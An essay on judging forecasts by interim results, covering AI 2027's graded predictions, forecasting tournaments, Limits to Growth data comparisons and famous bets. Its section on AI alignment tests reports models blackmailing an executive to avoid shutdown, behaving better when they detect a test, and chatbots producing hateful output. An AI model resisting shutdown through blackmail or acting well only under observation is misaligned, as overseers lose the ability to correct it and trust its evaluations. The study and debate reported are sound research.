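| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China's government merges its AI projects | mid-2026 | no sign of it by August 2026 |
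| China's lag behind the best American models | about 6 months | about 7 months |

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems for AI to fix. The forecasters expected the best score to rise from 72 percent to 85 percent within a few months, but it rose to 74.5 percent.

They also had to decide how much weight to give each prediction. A plain average of all fifteen would have been 75 percent, and the median 84 percent. Because seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, they averaged by category instead and reported the resulting lower figure, which was stricter than necessary.

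METR's estimate of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was growing at 104 percent of the pace implied by the group's 2025 model, but at only 66 percent of the pace shown on the group's published graph, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so 66 percent is the fairer grade for the prediction.

The most worrying result for the story was the forecasters' finding that they had overestimated, from the start, how much AI speeds up an AI company's own software research. The plot depends on that feedback loop. Their estimate of the speedup for the end of 2025 was about the same as the one they had originally made for the spring, when the story begins.

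At 65 percent of the story's pace, AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of during 2027. The group also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. The group had dropped its oldest predictions from the calculation, so the new figure doesn't show that AI sped up between the two gradings. The dropped predictions included the bad miss on SWE-bench, but also predictions about computing power, most of which had been on schedule.

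The forecasters called the story's account of mid-2026 "more of a miss", mainly because China's government had not taken over the country's AI projects. Their largest numerical error was on public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they had chosen to measure it. They wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. Perhaps they should have, but they would have had less reason to question the survey if its results had matched their prediction.

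The people who made the predictions also chose the measures, weights and verdicts. They published a spreadsheet of the numerical results, so anyone can redo the calculations. It is harder to check a verdict such as "fairly accurate", which they gave to their description of AI agents behaving like employees, while conceding that few people seemed to use the agents through office chat programs.

### Checks on other AI forecasters

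Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has published a partly independent check. It analyzed forecasts for 2025 that 421 people made around the start of that year. The AI Futures Project helped with the analysis, but most of the forecasts came from people outside that project.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
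| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Extremely hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Half of these forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that this would turn out extremely badly. They were roughly right to expect fast progress, but they greatly underestimated revenue, which critics often treat as a better sign of usefulness than test scores. Anyone who had expected AI to stall in 2025 would have done worse on all the technical questions.

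Yet one year of test scores was too little to show whose dates for advanced AI were better. In the survey, people who expected it after 2030 predicted the scores slightly better than people who expected it sooner, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Judging between early and late dates ought to be much easier than judging between forecasts of survival and extinction.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is a better comparison, because its participants disagreed sharply about extinction. By the middle of 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, with superforecasters further off. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal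 standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. Across four questions about AI's abilities, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions, though the experts made larger mistakes about green technology, where they expected too much progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy on the early questions and their estimates of any of the long-run risks. The early results therefore give almost no help in deciding whether the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk deserve more trust.

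More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

### Growth curves before the peak

Researchers have been comparing *The Limits to Growth* with later data for much longer. *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality* (Turner, 2008) compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the book's scenarios. The data matched the standard run, which ends in collapse, much better than they matched a scenario of sweeping technical improvements or one in which people deliberately stabilize population and industry. Turner's later paper, *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, extended the comparison to 2010. The American science-education center SERC reproduces its main figure in *Standard run graphs from Turner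 (2014)* (2015).

Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, used a newer version of the World3 model and found that two other scenarios now fitted better than the standard run. In one, the world has twice the resources and collapses from pollution. In the other, technology limits the damage to a moderate decline. In a summary for the Club of Rome, she explained that she couldn't tell which of the two the world was following, because for several quantities they diverge significantly only after 2020.

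In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted the model itself, using a computer to vary 35 of its numbers until the output came as close as possible to the last 50 years of data. The fit improved by 18 percent overall, though it became worse for food and human welfare. One of the adjusted values puts the share of working-age people in the labor force at 102 percent, which suggests that the adjustments did more to improve the fit than to make the values accurate. The adjusted model shows a collapse between 2024 and 2030, caused by running out of resources.

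The most recent check, Berndt Warm's *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, looked for the beginning of that collapse. *Limits to Growth Update* explains that Warm used motor vehicle production as a measurable stand-in. He reports that the expected slump "did not occur" and concludes that the model can give only rough guidelines.

Foresight Institute's *Acolytes of neo-Malthusian Apocalypticism* objects to all such comparisons and goes through Turner's graphs one at a time. Population, food and industrial output all rose or leveled off between 1970 and 2000, as the standard run requires, but they would also have done so if the world were going to keep growing steadily for another century. The essay argues that Turner never said what data would have counted against the collapse, and that nothing in his figures distinguishes a coming collapse from ordinary growth.

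An invented example shows how little the early years can reveal. One quantity starts at 100 in 1970 and grows by 2 percent a year forever. Another grows the same way, but with a hidden loss that is 0.1 in 1970 and doubles every five years.

| Year | Steady growth | Growth with a hidden loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 100 | 100 |
| 1990 | 149 | 147 |
| 2000 | 181 | 175 |
| 2010 | 221 | 195 |
| 2020 | 269 | 167 |
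| 2025 | 297 | 92 |

After twenty years the two differ by about 1 percent. That difference is too small to detect in the rough data these researchers had to use, where carbon dioxide concentration stands in for every kind of pollution. Nebel and colleagues concede the point about their own model, whose connections they call "only valid for the rising edge" of the curves. They also admit that resources and pollution, which cause the collapses, are the hardest to compare with real data.

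World3's complexity makes a good fit even less impressive. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) describes a columnist's attempt to rebuild the model from the original code. He counted more than 400 constants and other fixed values, which the modelers had to set from rough knowledge of the world, without statistical analysis of the errors. He judged the model "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument".

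The Foresight Institute is a little unfair to Turner, who did rule out a world that had changed course, because it fitted his data badly. His data therefore support the 1972 forecast's condition that growth would continue much as before, but not its claim that collapse would then follow.

A better test would look at the mechanism behind the forecast, by tracking the share of industrial capital that goes to mining and drilling. Turner explains that in World3 this share stays at about 5 percent until nearly half of the world's resources are gone. It then climbs steeply, reaching 60 percent when a quarter of the resources are left. People who expect steady growth don't expect such a climb. If the share began to climb, that would be evidence for the forecast some time before industrial output fell. If it stayed flat while resources ran down, that would be evidence against the forecast.

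*Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*, an essay sympathetic to World3, accepts that models are usually not predictions but argues that they can serve as predictions once the future they describe gets close, just as forecasters can plot the path of a storm. Using the model this way has the benefit of making it easier to refute. If industry is still growing after 2030, the recalibrated version will have failed by its own standard, though its defenders could recalibrate it again.

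### From capability to harm

*AI 2027* has the same weakness as the standard run. Its two endings, one in which AI kills nearly everyone and one in which people keep control, share every event up to the committee's vote in late 2027. Even if every prediction before the vote came true, the results would fit both endings equally well. The February and August gradings can therefore support the group's timeline forecasts, but not one ending over the other.

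The comparison with World3 is limited because the AI forecasters made riskier predictions. Mainstream demographers also expected population to keep growing after 1970, so that correct prediction is little reason to trust World3. Many well-informed people did not expect AI to advance as it has since 2022. Superforecasters, for example, gave a gold medal a 2.3 percent chance. People who predicted fast progress have therefore earned some trust in their forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

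Some critics have also named an AI capability that would count against their views. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" that will change society slowly. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk article they wrote with the *AI 2027* forecasters, they accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone develops and deploys "strong AGI" within the next decade. That is a fair commitment, but it concerns the speed of change, so they could be proved wrong even if AI never hurts anyone.

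A surprise about capability should still affect estimates of extinction somewhat. Suppose a superforecaster reached the group's median of 0.38 percent by giving a 50 percent chance to sufficiently powerful AI by 2100, and a 0.76 percent chance that such AI would then kill everyone. If recent progress convinces him that AI this powerful is certain to come by then, his estimate doubles to 0.76 percent, which is only about a quarter of the experts' 3 percent. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about what powerful AI would do, which can't be resolved by scores in mathematics or programming.

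### Tests of how AI behaves

Researchers use alignment evaluations to test whether an AI system acts on aims that its makers didn't intend. These evaluations are the closest thing to an interim check on predictions about more powerful systems, because researchers can run them on the weaker systems that exist today.

The most discussed evaluation of 2025 was Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, which gave each of sixteen models from several companies access to the email of a fictional firm. Each model could learn from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and models from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did so in about 80 percent. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

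To people who fear AI, this looked like an early version of what they had predicted, a system that resists being shut down without being asked to. Skeptics replied that the researchers had set up the situation so that blackmail was the obvious next step, and that a model trained on human writing had simply continued the story. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming AI to 1960s and 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, used too few control conditions and were quick to see human motives in the animals' behavior.

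In a variant of the test in Anthropic's study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it had written that the situation seemed real, and in under 7 percent of those where it had written that it was probably in a test. This makes the study harder to dismiss, because if the model had merely been playing along with a story, one would expect more blackmail in the runs it had called a test. But it also means that a model may behave well only because it has detected the test.

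The same doubt affects the encouraging results. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against covert behavior before acting. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. Optimists can fairly cite this as a sign that training works, but the researchers warned that the trained model also recognized tests more often, and that this explained part of the fall. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by a large panel of experts under Yoshua Bengio, found that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use. Good behavior in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it was.

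Reports from ordinary use are less ambiguous but rarer. *AI 2027* predicted that late in 2025 there would no longer be incidents in real use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. The AI Futures Project lists a possible counterexample: in July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". It is unclear how much users had provoked it. If the episode counts, AI behaved worse than *AI 2027* predicted, but the behavior was crude and public and had little in common with Agent-4's patient deception. More recently, Brendan Halstead suggested in the AI Futures Project's August update that problems with alignment and reasoning had already made AI systems less helpful to programmers. That would give companies a reason to work on alignment even if they don't believe AI could cause human extinction.

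How much these results should change a reader's mind depends on how likely each side thought they were. Suppose a worried forecaster had given a 90 percent chance that some laboratory would get a model to blackmail people in an artificial test by 2025, and a skeptic had given 60 percent. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and a reader who started at even odds between the two would move to 60 to 40 in the forecaster's favor. If the skeptic had said 10 percent, the ratio would be 9 and the odds would become 90 to 10. Hardly anybody published such numbers beforehand, so both sides can say that the results were about what they expected.

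Yudkowsky and Soares would probably not be reassured by good results from any of these tests. They argue in their book that an AI too weak to defeat humanity may behave differently from one that could, so engineers will have to get the second kind right at the first attempt. This is a serious argument, because the second kind would be more capable than the AIs tested. But if bad behavior in the tests counts as evidence for their view, good behavior must count at least somewhat against it. Suppose someone puts the danger at 50 percent and sees a 20 percent chance that next year's tests will go badly enough to raise her estimate to 70 percent. The average of her possible later estimates, weighted by their likelihood, must equal her current 50 percent, so she must lower her estimate to 45 percent if the tests go well.

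The most useful observations would be those about which the two sides make opposite predictions. One is whether AI systems in ordinary use begin to pursue and conceal aims that nobody gave them. Another is whether more capable models misbehave more or less often in tests they can't recognize as tests. A steady fall over several generations should count against Yudkowsky and Soares, and a steady rise against Barnett and his colleagues, who argue that today's models give little sign of plotting against people.

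### Simon and Ehrlich's metals

Both sides of a bet must agree in advance on how it will be decided. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep making raw materials cheaper, challenged pessimists to pick any of them and bet that the price would rise. Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, the physicists John Harte and John Holdren. The three picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and imagined buying $200 worth of each. If the same quantities of the metals cost more in total in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the three the difference. If the total was lower, they would pay him the difference.

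World population grew by more than 800 million during those ten years, and all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07, which means the metals had lost 58 percent of their value.

Ehrlich told the New York Times that the bet didn't mean anything. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well so far. With this joke he makes the Foresight Institute's point from the other side, since what people observe before a crash may look the same whether or not the crash is coming. But Ehrlich had chosen the metals himself, presumably because he thought their prices would show the scarcity he expected. He also said, reasonably, that metals were of marginal importance to the environment, but he could have raised that objection in 1980.

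In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon fifteen new bets on trends such as global temperature and farmland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. Each man was willing to bet on the part of the forecast where he expected to do well. Ehrlich would probably have won most of the fifteen, but that would not have shown whether people were going to starve.

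Simon was also lucky, because metal prices were unusually high in 1980 after the inflation of the 1970s. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later calculated that Ehrlich's side would have won in about 60 percent of the ten-year periods since 1900. The bet is therefore weaker evidence than its fame implies. It also barely tests World3, in which extraction would still have been cheap in the 1980s. The famines Ehrlich predicted did not happen, which is much stronger evidence against him than his $576.07 loss on the bet.

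### Rees, Pinker and the cause of a pandemic

In 2002 the British astronomer Martin Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event starting by the end of 2020. Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017, with $400 at stake for charity. The bet was a sensible interim test of Rees's larger warning that civilization had no better than even odds of surviving the century, because a smaller biological disaster is one of the things people should see first if he is right.

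Covid-19 then caused far more than a million casualties, so the outcome of the bet depended on where the virus came from. Rees would win if it had escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker if it had passed to people from animals without any such accident. When the two men wrote about the bet together in 2021, they could not name a winner. The size and date of the event were easy to check, but the bet also specified a cause, and scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about the virus's origin.

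A bet about AI could easily end the same way. If a power grid failed and thousands of people died, one side might blame an AI system pursuing its own aims, and the other might blame a badly written instruction or a human attacker. The bettors should say beforehand who will decide the cause and what records will be used.

### How to collect on the end of the world

In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world before January 1, 2030. Yudkowsky could not collect his winnings after human extinction, so Caplan paid him $100 up front. If AI has not ended the world by the deadline, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the bet's terms, the world has not ended if biological humans still live on the surface of the Earth.

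The bet is in effect a loan that Yudkowsky repays only if the world survives. Ignoring interest, he breaks even if the chance of survival is 50 percent, because half of the $200 repayment is the $100 he received. But $100 invested for thirteen years at 2 percent above inflation would grow to about $129. With that return, he breaks even or better only if the chance of survival is at most 129/200, or about 65 percent, so the chance of doom must be at least 35 percent.

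Even this figure depends heavily on the interest rate. Doubling the money in thirteen years comes to about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. Someone who would otherwise have to borrow at credit-card rates would benefit from taking Yudkowsky's side even if they expected no catastrophe. Yudkowsky also said, at least half in jest, that he was betting in order to use Caplan's well-known record of winning public bets to help the world survive until 2030.

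The arrangement also has practical limits. The pessimist gains nothing from the money unless he spends it before the end, and the optimist has to trust him to have $200 ready if the end doesn't come. Both problems grow with the stakes, so people can bet $100 this way, but few would lend a million dollars to someone who sincerely believes he will never have to repay it.

A doom bet reveals very little about people with moderate estimates. A loan of $100 at 2 percent above inflation would normally require a repayment of $122 in ten years, in today's dollars. If Hubinger could borrow at that rate and put the chance of extinction within the decade at exactly 10 percent, the fair repayment would be $122 divided by the 90 percent chance that he will be there to pay, or about $135. That raises the interest rate from 2 percent to 3.1 percent, and banks routinely charge some customers a percentage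 point more than others for much more ordinary reasons.
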